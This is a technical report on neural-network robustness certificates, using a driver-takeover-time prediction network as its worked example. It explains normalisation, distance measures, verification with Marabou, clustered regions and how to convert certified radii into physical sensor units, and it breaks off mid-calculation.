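# Robustness certificates over normalised features and real sensor noise in driving systems

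## What a robustness certificate is, and the driver-takeover network used as the example

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a neural network gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of a given one. It covers only the network and is not an official approval of the vehicle. Such a proof is useful because networks can produce unsafe predictions when an input is adversarial or merely unexpected, as Grese and Pasareanu explain in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, a guidance page for engineers. In a car, the usual cause of altered inputs is sensor error, the difference between a measured value and the true one.

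Suppose a supplier's report describes a driver-monitoring network as "robust within 0.03". The deployer, who puts the system into use and is responsible for the claim that it is safe enough, needs to know whether an ordinary eye-tracker error is smaller than that. Eye-tracker errors are measured in millimetres, degrees or pixels, but 0.03 is a distance on a scale that the developers computed from their training data. To compare the two, the deployer has to find out how the developers built the scale and how they measured distance on it.

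### Features, scaling and distance

A network of this kind does not receive raw sensor signals. It receives a feature vector, a list of numbers that software computes from the signals: pupil size over the last few seconds, say, or the car's speed. These numbers differ greatly in magnitude, and developers usually bring them to a common scale before training. This step is normalisation. Standard scaling takes each feature x, subtracts its mean μ in the training data and divides by its standard deviation σ:

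z = (x − μ) / σ

Min-max scaling uses the smallest and largest training values instead:

z = (x − min) / (max − min)

After standard scaling, one unit is one standard deviation of the feature, and after min-max scaling it is the feature's whole range. Either way, the rescaled vectors are in a normalised feature space, where one unit is a different physical amount for each feature.

In an invented example with two features, pupil diameter has a mean of 3.5 mm and a standard deviation of 0.5 mm, and speed has a mean of 40 mph and a standard deviation of 10 mph. After standardisation, a driver with 4.0 mm pupils at 45 mph is the point (1.0, 0.5). A change of 0.03 in a standardised feature is 0.015 mm of pupil diameter or 0.3 mph of speed. If the developers had instead min-max scaled pupil diameter over a range of 2 to 7 mm, the same 0.03 would be 0.15 mm, ten times as much, but the supplier's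 sentence would be the same.

Distance needs a definition too. The maximum-change distance, which mathematicians write L∞, is the largest change in any single feature:

‖x′ − x‖∞ = max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

The Euclidean distance, L2, is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If 25 features each move by 0.03, the maximum-change distance is 0.03 and the Euclidean distance is 0.15. A certificate's perturbation set is the set of altered inputs it covers. When that set allows every normalised feature the same maximum change, it is called a uniform ball, though its shape is a box with equal sides.

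Local robustness joins these pieces. A network is locally robust at an input x, within a distance δ, if

class(x′) = class(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ

and the certified radius is the largest δ for which someone has proved this. To see it in numbers, let a toy classifier label the driver "slow" when 2z₁ + z₂ is above 2.6, and "medium" otherwise, where z₁ is the scaled pupil size and z₂ the scaled speed. At (1.0, 0.5) the sum is 2.5, so the label is "medium". The worst that a uniform ball of radius 0.03 permits is to raise both features by 0.03, which gives 2.59. The label holds. With a radius of 0.04 the point (1.04, 0.54) comes into the box, the sum reaches 2.62 and the label flips. The limit lies at 0.1/3, about 0.033.

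Under the Euclidean distance, the same classifier at the same input is robust up to a radius of 0.1/√5, about 0.045, because this distance does not let both features change by the full radius at once. At a radius of 0.04, the classifier is therefore robust under the Euclidean distance but not under the other, so a radius is incomplete without its distance.

Grese and Pasareanu define two properties related to local robustness. Targeted robustness rules out one particular change in the label, such as from a fast-reacting driver to a slow one. Sensitivity concerns changes to a single feature while the others stay fixed. In the toy case, the label flips after a rise of 0.05 in the pupil feature alone or 0.1 in the speed feature alone, so the classifier is twice as sensitive to pupil size. Both figures are larger than the 0.033 that holds when the two features change together, so a deployer who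 mistook a single-feature figure for a joint one would overestimate the network's robustness.

### How a verifier finds a proof or a counterexample

The toy case needs only simple arithmetic because the classifier is one straight line, so the worst input is at a corner of the box. Real networks are nonlinear, and many use ReLU units, which pass positive values on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Each unit can therefore be in either of two states, so 50 units have up to 2⁵⁰ joint states, about a million billion. Testing random inputs may find one that flips the answer, but failing to find one, however many are tested, does not prove that none exists.

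A verifier is a program that proves such a statement or returns a counterexample. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes Marabou, an open-source verifier from Stanford University, the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and other groups that works by solving constraints. The user supplies the network, the permitted range of each input, and the condition that would violate robustness, which is that some other class scores at least as high as the original one. Marabou then searches for values that satisfy all of these constraints. It first pushes the input ranges through the network layer by layer. In a small box, many ReLU units can only be in one state, so they become linear equations. Marabou then picks one of the undecided units, splits the problem into that unit's two states, tightens the ranges again in each branch, and repeats. If it finds values that fit every constraint,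 those values are a counterexample. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the network is robust over the whole box. For the toy classifier with radius 0.03, the query would be to find z₁ between 0.97 and 1.03 and z₂ between 0.47 and 0.53 such that 2z₁ + z₂ is above 2.6, and no such pair exists.

A run may also hit its time limit, which proves nothing in either direction. The yearly competition for these tools gives 10 points for a correct answer, none for a timeout and minus 150 for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). α,β-CROWN, which computes bounds on graphics processors, won in 2026. Marabou, second in 2023, did not compete in 2026, though researchers still build on it. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats Marabou and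 α,β-CROWN as two state-of-the-art verifiers of different types.

To guard against errors in the verifier itself, Marabou can write out its reasoning as a proof that a separate program checks. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents a method that makes these proofs about ten times smaller. Rounding is a harder problem. Ladner and colleagues note that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while a running network rounds its numbers, so an input extremely close to the boundary between two classes may be classified differently depending on the software. This matters little for sensor errors of ordinary size, but it is a reason not to rely on the last decimal of a certified radius.

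### Why a car would predict takeover time

The example throughout this report is a network that predicts how quickly a driver will take back control of a conditionally automated car. In these cars, classed as Level 3 on SAE International's scale, the driver need not watch the road but must take over when the system reaches its limits. Takeover time is the time between the car's request and the driver taking control, and the car has to make the request early enough to allow for this delay.

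No fixed time budget for a takeover suits every driver. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles and cites a meta-analysis in which the mean takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an average of 2.72. The distributions have a long tail of slow responders, so a budget based on the average driver leaves some people too little time. If the budget is very generous, drivers may take an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore favour an adaptive budget consisting of a predicted takeover time plus a buffer. Any error in the prediction then changes how much time the driver gets. If a small disturbance in the eye-tracking data turns a "slow" prediction into a "fast" one, the car may request the takeover too late.

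### The Virginia simulator study

Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues (2021), in *DeepTake*, built a predictor of this kind at the University of Virginia, with a co-author at Bar-Ilan University. They recruited 20 drivers aged 18 to 30 and kept the data of 17, since the other three had lost biometric data and many missing values. Each driver sat at a gaming steering wheel in front of a 30-inch monitor and, while the simulated car drove itself, talked with the experimenter, used a phone, read articles or solved arithmetic problems. In each of three trials the driver met 15 takeover situations. Six of the 15 had a correct alarm, six a false alarm and three no alarm at all. To take over, the driver pressed two buttons on the wheel at the same time, and the press stopped the clock. (Liang and colleagues count to the first deliberate steering or braking input instead, so takeover times from different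 studies do not always measure the same event.)

Three sets of instruments recorded the drive:

| Instrument | Signals | Readings per second | Readings in 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobii Pro Glasses 2, worn on the head | gaze position, pupil size, fixations | 60 | 600 |
| Shimmer3+ wearable sensor | pulse, skin conductance | 256 | 2,560 |
| Driving simulator | speed, lane position, steering and pedal angles, distance to hazard | 20 | 200 |

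The network was meant to predict takeover before any request, so Pakdamanian and colleagues used only the 10 seconds before each request, after also trying windows of 2 and 18 seconds. They cleaned and smoothed the signals in each window, filled gaps with mean values and computed features. They then applied standard scaling to most features and min-max scaling to those from the pulse signal. A single radius over all of DeepTake's inputs would therefore be measured in standard deviations for some features and in fractions of the full range for others.

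The paper reports about 2 million observations (2,560 readings × 45 situations × 17 drivers), which come from 765 separate takeover situations. Normalisation takes its means and standard deviations from the training data, so the scale for measuring any certificate on such data depends on a few hundred situations and 17 young people in a laboratory. The scenarios had sunny weather and no surrounding traffic. Pakdamanian and colleagues list the simple simulator and the lack of road data among the study's limits.

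### DeepTake and the network that was verified

DeepTake is one of two driver-takeover networks that are easily confused. It uses eye movements, pulse, skin conductance, vehicle signals, the type of side task and a survey about workload and stress that drivers filled in beforehand. It has hidden layers of 23, 14 and 8 units, and separate versions predict whether the driver will take over, how soon and how well. Its best-known figure, 93% accuracy on takeover time, is for three classes: under 2.6 seconds, 2.6 to 6.1 seconds, and longer. With five classes, accuracy fell to 77%.

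The certificates are for a different network, which Grese, Pasareanu and Pakdamanian verified with Marabou in *Formal Analysis of a Neural Network Predictor in Shared-Control Autonomous Driving* (2021).

| | DeepTake | Verified network |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | eye, pulse, skin, survey, side-task and vehicle features | 25 eye and vehicle features |
| Hidden layers | 23, 14 and 8 units | 21, 18 and 11 units |
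| Takeover-time classes | three (five in a further test) | five |
| Accuracy on takeover time | 93% (77% with five classes) | about 86% |

Both networks came out of Safe-SCAD, a project on shared control of cars described on the University of York's *Safety of shared control in autonomous driving (Safe-SCAD)* page. The project also produced a controller for driver alerts. The networks are easy to confuse, partly because the DeepTake paper cites the verification work as a validation of DeepTake. But a certificate holds for only one network with one fixed set of weights, so Marabou's proofs about the 21-18-11 network don't apply to the 23-14-8 one. A safety file that paired DeepTake's 93% with the other network's certified radius would describe a system that nobody has built. Unlike DeepTake, the verified network has no pulse or skin features, so its certificates only need to cover errors in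 the eye tracker and the vehicle signals.

*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) still cites DeepTake's accuracy figures, but objects that most such models learn offline and do not update while the car is driving, which may make them brittle when a driver reacts unusually. The objection is fair, but a certificate depends on the weights staying fixed, so a network that kept learning on the road would need a new proof after every update.

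### Driver monitoring in cars in 2026

Cameras that watch the driver have become ordinary equipment in Europe since the study. From 7 July 2026, every new car and van in the EU must have an advanced driver distraction warning, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). The Commission's legal definition specifies what the system does, which is to help drivers keep paying attention to traffic and warn them when they are distracted. In practice, this means a camera behind the steering wheel, according to the French government site Service Public. The Romanian daily Adevărul's *Camere inteligente în toate mașinile noi* describes an infrared camera that follows head position and gaze direction. The system warns drivers when they have looked away for more than 6 seconds at 20 to 50 km/h, or for more than 3.5 seconds at higher speeds.

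Safety ratings go further than the law. The *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) from Euro NCAP, which gives new cars their star ratings in Europe, offers up to 25 points for detecting and responding to long and short distraction, phone use, drowsiness and other impairment, microsleep, sleep and an unresponsive driver. It offers no points for predicting takeover time, but it does set out the conditions in which a system must work, from 1 lux at night to 100,000 lux by day, with eyelid openings from 6 to 12 mm and with a face mask on. If dark sunglasses or a fringe over the eyes prevent the camera from monitoring the driver, the car must tell the driver within ten seconds.

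The Virginia drivers wore a head-mounted eye tracker, which the experimenters calibrated before every trial. A production camera sits behind the wheel, at a distance from the face, and has to work for any driver in any light. A simulator also computes the car's lane position exactly, whereas a car on the road has to estimate it from its own sensors. In a 2026 car, the verified network would therefore receive data from different instruments than those that supplied its training data, with errors that the study never measured.

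## Reading what the certificate proves

A deployer has to establish what a certificate proves before judging whether it covers the errors of a real sensor. This means identifying the network, inputs, distance measure, radius and property involved, and checking whether the radius is exact or a safe underestimate. ISO/IEC's 2022 draft standard on the robustness of neural networks similarly requires anyone who uses a "stability criterion" to define at least the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the expected property.

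Grese, Pasareanu and Pakdamanian presented their analysis of the takeover network at the AIAA SciTech 2021 Forum, according to the University of York, and the Safe-SCAD project's report contains it as Appendix B. Their answers are these:

| Question | Answer in the 2021 analysis |
|---|---|
| Which network? | the 21-18-11 takeover-time network, with 25 inputs and five classes |
| Which inputs? | about 2,500 for local robustness, 500 for targeted robustness, and the centres of clustered regions |
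| Which distance? | the maximum change in any normalised feature, but a Euclidean length for the regions |
| Which radius? | local: mean 0.0265, minimum 0.00011, maximum 0.658; targeted: mean 0.0739, minimum 0.0013 |
| Which property? | an unchanged label; no change from "slow" to "fast"; an unchanged label when one feature moves |
| Exact or loose? | close to exact, because Marabou can find counterexamples as well as proofs |

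### The network and the inputs

The program that runs in the car may differ from the network that Marabou verified, because engineers often compress a network or run it at lower numerical precision. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a proof about the ideal network need not hold for the deployed one. They built networks that detect the order and precision of the computer's arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly, and these networks misled every verifier in the study. They designed the networks to deceive, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary takeover network would behave this way. A deployer can still reasonably ask the supplier to rerun the certified inputs on the car's own computer.

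The last layer of the network needs a check too. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017), the method behind the 2021 clustering, used Marabou's predecessor Reluplex, which leaves out the final softmax layer. Softmax turns the network's scores into probabilities without changing their order, so a proof about the scores is also a proof about the label. But if the car acts on "fast" only when its probability is above 90%, a disturbance could push the probability below 90% without changing the label, and a label certificate does not rule that out.

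The 2,500 local certificates cover 2,500 separate boxes in a 25-dimensional space. A driver on the road produces new feature vectors, and the proofs apply to a new vector only if it falls inside one of the boxes. ISO/IEC's draft identifies this as the drawback of local properties, since the guarantee does not extend to other samples in the dataset, let alone to samples outside it. The 2,500 results still help estimate how robust the network tends to be near data of this kind, but that estimate is a statistical inference and depends on how the developers chose the inputs. Proofs around training points are common. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) also used Marabou to check one property at each training point, because of the tool's limitations.

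### How to read a radius of 0.0265

A verifier checks one distance at a time, so finding a radius takes several runs. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certified networks, notes that a complete verifier can do this by bisection. Suppose the label holds at distance 0 and fails somewhere within distance 1. If the verifier finds a counterexample at 0.5, it checks 0.25 next. Each run halves the interval containing the radius, so after 14 runs the interval is about 0.00006 wide.

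The search ends with the largest distance that has a proof and the smallest that has a counterexample, and the true limit lies between them. Grese and Pasareanu describe local robustness by the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, which corresponds to the counterexample distance, but a certified radius has to be a distance with a proof. For a radius of 0.0265, the gap between the two distances hardly matters if the search was reasonably fine, but a radius of 0.00011 means little unless the last search steps were much smaller than that.

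Numerical tolerances also matter at this scale, since an input tolerance of 0.0001 would nearly double the width of a box of half-width 0.00011. The verifiers' competition used to accept counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small fixed amount. Ladner and colleagues point out that one verifier could then prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to lie exactly within the stated limits.

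The spread of the results is more important than their mean. The largest radius, 0.658, is about 25 times the mean, and the smallest is about 1/240 of it. A supplier who rounded the mean and wrote "robust within 0.03" would be wrong about many of the inputs. Because no radius is negative and the mean is 0.0265, at most 88% of the inputs (0.0265/0.03) can have a radius of 0.03 or more, so at least about 290 of the 2,500 fall short. The true number is probably higher, since a few large radii pull up the mean. A deployer should ask for the whole distribution, or at least for the share of inputs whose radius exceeds the expected sensor error.

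The tiny minimum is less alarming than it looks, because any classifier with more than one label has boundaries between its labels, and some inputs lie close to them. Gopinath and colleagues therefore reject the requirement that all similar inputs share a label, since it fails at legitimate boundaries. If two neighbouring classes meet at 2.6 seconds, a driver who needs 2.59 seconds and one who needs 2.61 belong in different classes, and a small disturbance may reasonably move one into the other. How serious a label change is depends on which label replaces the original one.

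### Exact radii, safe underestimates and test results

Brau and colleagues call a verifier complete if it returns a counterexample whenever the network is not robust. Given enough time, Marabou's case-by-case search is complete, so its radius is close to the true distance at which the label flips. An incomplete verifier replaces the network with a simpler approximation that contains all of the network's possible outputs. It runs faster but may return "unknown" for a robust network. Its radius is safe to rely on but may be far smaller than the true distance. If one supplier reports a radius of 0.02 from an incomplete verifier and another reports 0.03 from a complete one, the deployer cannot tell which network is more robust.

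A summary can leave out inconclusive runs, which the published standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), lists among the possible results of a formal method. If a supplier averages only the inputs where the verifier finished, the average describes the easier cases. Inconclusive runs can be common. Gopinath and colleagues ran Reluplex on 40 regions of an aircraft collision-avoidance network, with a limit of 12 hours each, and it completed the proof against every other label for 18. For nine more, it completed the proof against some labels and ran out of time on the rest, and for three it settled none.

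Testing cannot certify a robustness radius, because random samples seldom hit the worst combination of changes, especially when there are many inputs. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) sampled random points around images and found that more than 98% of them satisfied a label-based robustness condition. But for an accurate, ordinarily trained network, the verifier Marabou could prove robustness for at most 1.5% of the images.

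### Which change the proof rules out

Local robustness rules out every change of label, including harmless ones. For takeover timing, the dangerous change is from "slow" to "fast". Grese, Pasareanu and Pakdamanian tested for that change on 500 inputs and found a mean radius of 0.0739 and a minimum of 0.0013.

The mean targeted radius is almost three times the mean local radius, but this doesn't show that the network is more robust. Ruling out one label is easier than ruling out all the other labels, so the targeted radius at any input is at least as large as the local radius. The two means also come from different sets of inputs. The minimum deserves more attention here than it did for local robustness. Near at least one of the 500 inputs, the analysis could exclude the dangerous error only for changes up to 0.0013.

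Suppliers may use "targeted" to describe a weaker guarantee. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a classifier could mistake a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign, which is much worse than mistaking it for a no-passing sign. The method picks the features most likely to cause that error and proves that changing only those features, with all others fixed, cannot cause it. In a car, the eye tracker and the vehicle sensors all have errors at the same time, so a deployer needs to know whether the proof covers changes to every feature at once.

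The 2021 analysis also measured the network's sensitivity to each feature separately. The network was most sensitive to the steering-wheel feature, which needed the smallest change to flip the label, and least sensitive to horizontal fixation position. This ranking is in normalised units and may change when they are converted to degrees or pixels.

Grese and Pasareanu describe a refinement that finds separate limits for upward and downward changes. In the toy classifier from the previous section, which outputs "slow" when 2z₁ + z₂ is above 2.6, raising the pupil feature by 0.05 changes the label from "medium" to "slow", but lowering it by any amount does not. A single symmetric limit of 0.05 omits this difference, which matters for a sensor that always errs in the same direction.

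In the standard, ISO/IEC defines "sensitivity" differently, as the extent to which a network's output varies when its inputs change, without restricting the change to one feature. It uses "stability" for the extent to which the output stays the same. A deployer who reads "sensitivity analysis" in a report should check which meaning the supplier intended.

### An unchanged label can be a wrong label

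The definition of local robustness does not include the driver's actual takeover time. Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate for a confidently wrong prediction guarantees only that the network stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

The takeover network was right about 86% of the time. At the same error rate, about 350 certificates in a sample of 2,500 inputs would certify a wrong label, unless someone removed the errors. Some of these could have large radii and raise the mean radius.

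Grese, Pasareanu and Pakdamanian met this problem in their clustered regions and dropped 484 of them, roughly one in twelve, because the network misclassified their centres. They were right to do so, since a proof there would have certified that the network makes the same mistake throughout the region. But the network agreed with the data at the centre of every remaining region, so those regions can't be used to estimate how often it is right. At run time the car has no true labels, so it can't select regions this way.

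Brau and colleagues describe certified robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. If a network classifies 86 of 100 test inputs correctly, and 50 of those 86 have a certified radius of at least 0.03, its certified robust accuracy at 0.03 is 50%. At radius zero the measure equals ordinary accuracy, and it cannot rise as the radius grows. It is more useful to a deployer than a mean radius because wrong answers don't count towards it, however large their certified radius.

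### From single inputs to clustered regions

Certificates around individual inputs cover very little of the input space. To cover more, the 2021 analysis grouped the data with DeepSafe's label-guided clustering and reported 5,654 regions.

The method starts with k-means clustering, which divides points into k groups by distance, with k set to the number of labels. If a group contains points with different labels, the algorithm divides it again until every group has a single label. The centre of each group is the average of its members. Gopinath and colleagues set the radius to the members' average distance from the centre instead of the largest distance, because the edges of a group often lie where data are sparse. A verifier then checks whether the network gives the same label everywhere within that radius of the centre.

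This assumes that every point in the region has the same true label, which no verifier can prove. Gopinath and colleagues state this as a hypothesis and warn that it may fail if the training data are not representative. They were able to ask the developers of the aircraft system to judge the results. Takeover times are harder to judge because two drivers with almost identical eye movements may respond at different speeds. The region's centre is also an average, so it may be a combination of features that no driver produced.

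Grese and Pasareanu suggest that a car could store the verified regions in searchable form, look up each new feature vector while driving, and treat the prediction as more trustworthy if the vector lies inside a region. This requires the stored regions to have the same shape as the ones the verifier checked.

### A box reported as a ball

The formulas and code printed with the 2021 analysis appear to mix two distances. On a reading of them, Marabou checked each region as a box, in which every normalised feature may move by up to e from the centre. The radius reported for the region is the Euclidean length of a vector with e in all 25 places:

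r = √(e² + e² + … + e²) = √25 · e = 5e

This is the distance from the centre of the box to a corner. But the printed guarantee covers every point whose distance from the centre is below the verified radius. If that distance is Euclidean, the guarantee describes a ball of radius 5e, which contains the whole box and also extends far beyond every face.

If e = 0.01, the reported radius is 0.05. Suppose a new feature vector differs from the centre only in its steering-wheel feature, which is 0.04 higher. Its Euclidean distance from the centre is 0.04, so a lookup that compares this distance with 0.05 accepts it. But Marabou checked changes in that feature only up to 0.01, and the network is more sensitive to it than to any other feature.

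An unverified point may still have the right label, but in the toy classifier the mismatch can produce a wrong acceptance. At the input (1.0, 0.5), the label "medium" holds over a box of half-width 0.033. The length of the vector (0.033, 0.033) is about 0.047. The point (1.041, 0.521) is at a Euclidean distance of 0.046 from the input, so the lookup accepts it. But the label there is "slow", because 2 × 1.041 + 0.521 is 2.603, which is above 2.6.

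The conversion from e to 5e is correct only in a special case. If the boundary between two labels is a flat surface, with weights w₁ to w₂₅ on the features and a score gap of m at the centre, the two limits are

box: m / (|w₁| + … + |w₂₅|)

ball: m / √(w₁² + … + w₂₅²)

The ball's limit is five times the box's only if all 25 weights have the same size. If the label depends on a single feature, the two limits are equal, and a radius of 5e is five times what the certificate proves. The sensitivity results show that the features of the takeover network do not all matter equally, so there is no reason to expect a fivefold difference.

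In 25 dimensions, the ball has about 8.5 million times the volume of the box, so the proof covers very little of the ball. This ratio is not the probability of a wrong acceptance, because real feature vectors are not spread evenly through the space. Every point that Marabou verified lies in the ball, so the lookup never rejects one of them, but it may accept many points that Marabou did not verify.

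Gopinath and colleagues faced a similar mismatch in DeepSafe. They clustered the aircraft data by Euclidean distance, which Reluplex could not express, so they verified a smaller region in which the absolute changes of all features add up to at most the same radius r. They claimed robustness only for this region, which lies inside the Euclidean ball of radius r because the sum of the absolute changes is never less than the Euclidean distance. Their paper prints this inequality the wrong way round, but its conclusion is right.

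The repair for the takeover regions needs no new proofs. The lookup should store e and accept a vector only if every feature is within e of its value at the centre. If only the reported radius is available, dividing it by 5 recovers e. A Euclidean test with radius e would also be safe, but it would exclude most of the verified box. The local-robustness figures, including the mean of 0.0265, do not seem to need this correction, since Grese and Pasareanu write the verified region there as x ± δ.

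A deployer who has only the list of regions can still look for the fault. A network gives each point one label, so two correctly stated regions with different labels cannot overlap. If the Euclidean distance between the centres of two regions with different labels is less than the sum of their radii, the regions overlap and at least one radius is too large. Finding no overlap does not show that the radii are right.

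### Label certificates and bounds on the output

Some certificates do not mention the label. They limit how far the network's scores can move, and suppliers describe this as robustness too. Casadio and colleagues separate the definitions. In their terms, classification robustness means that the correct class keeps the highest score throughout the neighbourhood. Standard robustness means that the output moves by no more than a fixed amount Δ:

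‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ Δ for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Lipschitz robustness is stricter, and ties the movement of the output to the size of the disturbance through a constant L:

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖

An output bound protects the label only if it is small compared with the margin, the gap between the highest score and the next one. Suppose "medium" has a score of 3.1 and "slow" has 2.5, a margin of 0.6. If no score can move by more than 0.2, the worst case is 2.9 against 2.7, and the label holds. If scores can move by 0.4, the worst case is 2.7 against 2.9, and the label may flip. The winning score can fall while its rival rises, so the condition is

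2Δ < margin

With a known Lipschitz constant this becomes a radius. Brau and colleagues give the general theorem. For the maximum-change distance, applied to inputs and scores alike, the label cannot change within

margin / (2L)

and for the Euclidean distance the 2 becomes √2. With a margin of 0.6 and L = 10, the first formula gives 0.03.

In practice, the weak point is the estimate of L. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid value with little computation, but that value is usually much too large. If the estimate is 1,000 instead of 10, the certified radius shrinks to 0.0003, and the output bound for a disturbance of 0.03 is 30, fifty times the margin. This bound is valid but too loose to show whether the label changes. Bindra (2026), in *When Certificates Fail*, makes the same point about loose constants and reports brain-signal decoders whose output bounds held while their accuracy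 fell.

Casadio and colleagues trained small networks to limit how much their outputs change, then used Marabou to try to prove each property on test images. For pictures of clothing, Marabou proved standard robustness for 100% of the images but classification robustness for only 34%. For traffic signs, the figures were 97% and 4.5%. Part of this gap comes from misclassified images, which fail automatically because the paper's definition of classification robustness requires the correct label. Even so, a supplier could truthfully report "97% verified robust" for the traffic-sign network, although it was proved to keep the correct label on only 4.5% of images.

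Wang and colleagues use a stricter test for the label. Their solver computes the lowest and highest possible score for each class, and they count the label as safe if the lowest score of the predicted class is above the highest score of every other class. Passing this test is enough to show that the label is safe, but a safe label can still fail it. For example, if "medium" ranges from 2.5 to 3.5 and "slow" from 2.0 to 3.0, the ranges overlap and the label fails. But if the two scores always rise and fall together, "medium" stays ahead by 0.5 at every input. Marabou can prove this case because its query compares both scores at the same input.

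Casadio and colleagues prefer output bounds to label properties where there is a choice, partly because some inputs are ambiguous and a small change in them ought to change the class. An output bound would suit a network that predicts takeover time in seconds, because an engineer could add a guarantee that the prediction moves by at most 0.3 seconds to a time budget. The 2021 network, however, outputs one of five classes. If the car uses only the class, the deployer needs a label certificate, or an output bound together with the margin at each certified input.

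## Converting the certified radius into physical units

Grese and Pasareanu never give their perturbation δ in physical units, so a deployer has to convert the mean certified radius of 0.0265 before comparing it with a sensor's error. The conversion takes one multiplication per feature, but it requires the constants the developers used to scale the features.

### From normalised units to miles per hour and pixels

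Under standard scaling, a sensor error that changes x to x′ changes the scaled value by

(x′ − μ)/σ − (x − μ)/σ = (x′ − x)/σ

The mean cancels, and only the standard deviation matters. A radius e therefore allows feature i to move by

standard scaling: |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ e · σᵢ

min-max scaling: |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ e · (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

A ball with the same radius for all 25 standardised features becomes a box in physical units, with a different half-width for each feature. The proof covers every combination of changes inside that box. A physical error of size *a* becomes *a*/σ on the standardised scale, where σ is the feature's standard deviation.

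The car needs μ and σ to scale each new reading, so a supplier always has these numbers, even if the report leaves them out. For the takeover network, the standard deviations do not seem to be in print. Pakdamanian and colleagues do list the values that each DeepTake feature takes, and a range R puts a ceiling on the standard deviation. No value lies further than R/2 from the middle of the range, so the average squared distance from the middle is at most R²/4. The average squared distance from the mean is never larger than that from any other point, so

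σ ≤ R/2

A feature reaches this ceiling only if half of its values are at each end of the range. If the values spread evenly over the range, the standard deviation is R/√12, or about 0.29 R. The table applies both figures to the mean radius of 0.0265:

| Feature | Range in DeepTake | Allowed change, ceiling | Allowed change, even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0 to 55 mph | 0.73 mph | 0.42 mph |
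| Distance to right lane edge | 0.73 to 2.4 m | 2.2 cm | 1.3 cm |
| Distance to left lane edge | 1.02 to 2.8 m | 2.4 cm | 1.4 cm |
| Distance to hazard | 98 to 131 m | 0.44 m | 0.25 m |
| Steering-wheel angle | −180° to 114° | 3.9° | 2.2° |
| Brake-pedal angle | 0° to 17° | 0.23° | 0.13° |
| Horizontal gaze position | 1,920 pixels | 25 pixels | 15 pixels |
| Vertical gaze position | 1,080 pixels | 14 pixels | 8 pixels |
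| Pupil size | 0 to 7 (presumably mm) | 0.09 mm | 0.05 mm |
| Fixation duration | 100 to 1,500 ms | 19 ms | 11 ms |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. The ranges come from the same user study as the verified network's data, but the developers processed the two feature sets differently. If the verified network's data exceeded a printed range, the ceiling for that feature would rise. The table also assumes standard scaling, which DeepTake used for its eye and vehicle features. With min-max scaling, every allowance would be exactly twice the ceiling.

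The even-spread column may overstate the allowance for some features. The experimenters told drivers to follow a lead car and stay below 47 mph, so most speeds were probably close together. With a standard deviation of 5 mph, the allowance for speed would be 0.13 mph instead of 0.42. The standard deviation can be very small even when the range is wide. If each of the 765 takeover situations supplied one speed, and all but two were in the middle of the range, the standard deviation could be as low as 1.4 mph and the allowance 0.04 mph. A deployer should therefore ask the supplier for the 25 standard deviations and not rely on the ranges.

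The table uses an average radius, but the ceilings vary far more between individual inputs than between the table's two columns. They range from 0.003 mph and 0.1 pixels at the smallest local radius in the 2021 analysis (0.00011) to 18 mph and 632 pixels at the largest (0.658). For the dangerous change from "slow" to "fast", the mean radius of 0.0739 gives ceilings of 2.0 mph and 71 pixels.

### The unit depends on the dataset

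A standard deviation measures how varied the training drives were and contains almost no information about the sensor's accuracy. Suppose two developers use the same speed sensor. One collects drives on a motorway, where speed has a standard deviation of 5 mph, and the other also includes town traffic and gets 15 mph. A radius of 0.0265 allows an error of 0.13 mph in the first case and 0.40 mph in the second.

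In practice the second developer would also train a different network, with different radii. The toy classifier from the earlier sections separates the effect of the scale from the effect of training. In physical units, with pupil size p and speed s, its rule for "slow", 2z₁ + z₂ > 2.6, becomes

4p + 0.1s > 20.6

Now let the developers scale speed by 20 mph instead of 10 and double the classifier's weight on speed to compensate. The rule in physical units stays the same, so every driver gets the same label as before. For the driver with 4.0 mm pupils at 45 mph, the certificate changes:

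| Standard deviation used for speed | Certified radius | Allowed change in pupil size | Allowed change in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 0.033 | 0.017 mm | 0.33 mph |
| 20 mph | 0.025 | 0.0125 mm | 0.50 mph |

The radius falls by a quarter, although the classifier's behaviour has not changed. The certified box also becomes wider in speed and narrower in pupil size. Two suppliers' radii are therefore comparable only if both used the same scaling constants, and a rise in the radius between software versions may come from the scaling alone.

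Routine data preparation changes the constants too. Developers often upsample rare classes, which means adding copies or synthetic examples until each class is equally common. Pakdamanian and colleagues used SMOTE, a method that creates new examples between neighbouring real ones. Suppose that slow responders make up 10% of the data and drove at 30 mph on average, that everyone else averaged 45 mph, and that speeds within each group have a standard deviation of 5 mph. The standard deviation of the whole dataset is then

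√(5² + 0.1 × 0.9 × 15²) ≈ 6.7 mph

If upsampling raises the slow group to half of the data and leaves the spread within each group unchanged, the figure becomes

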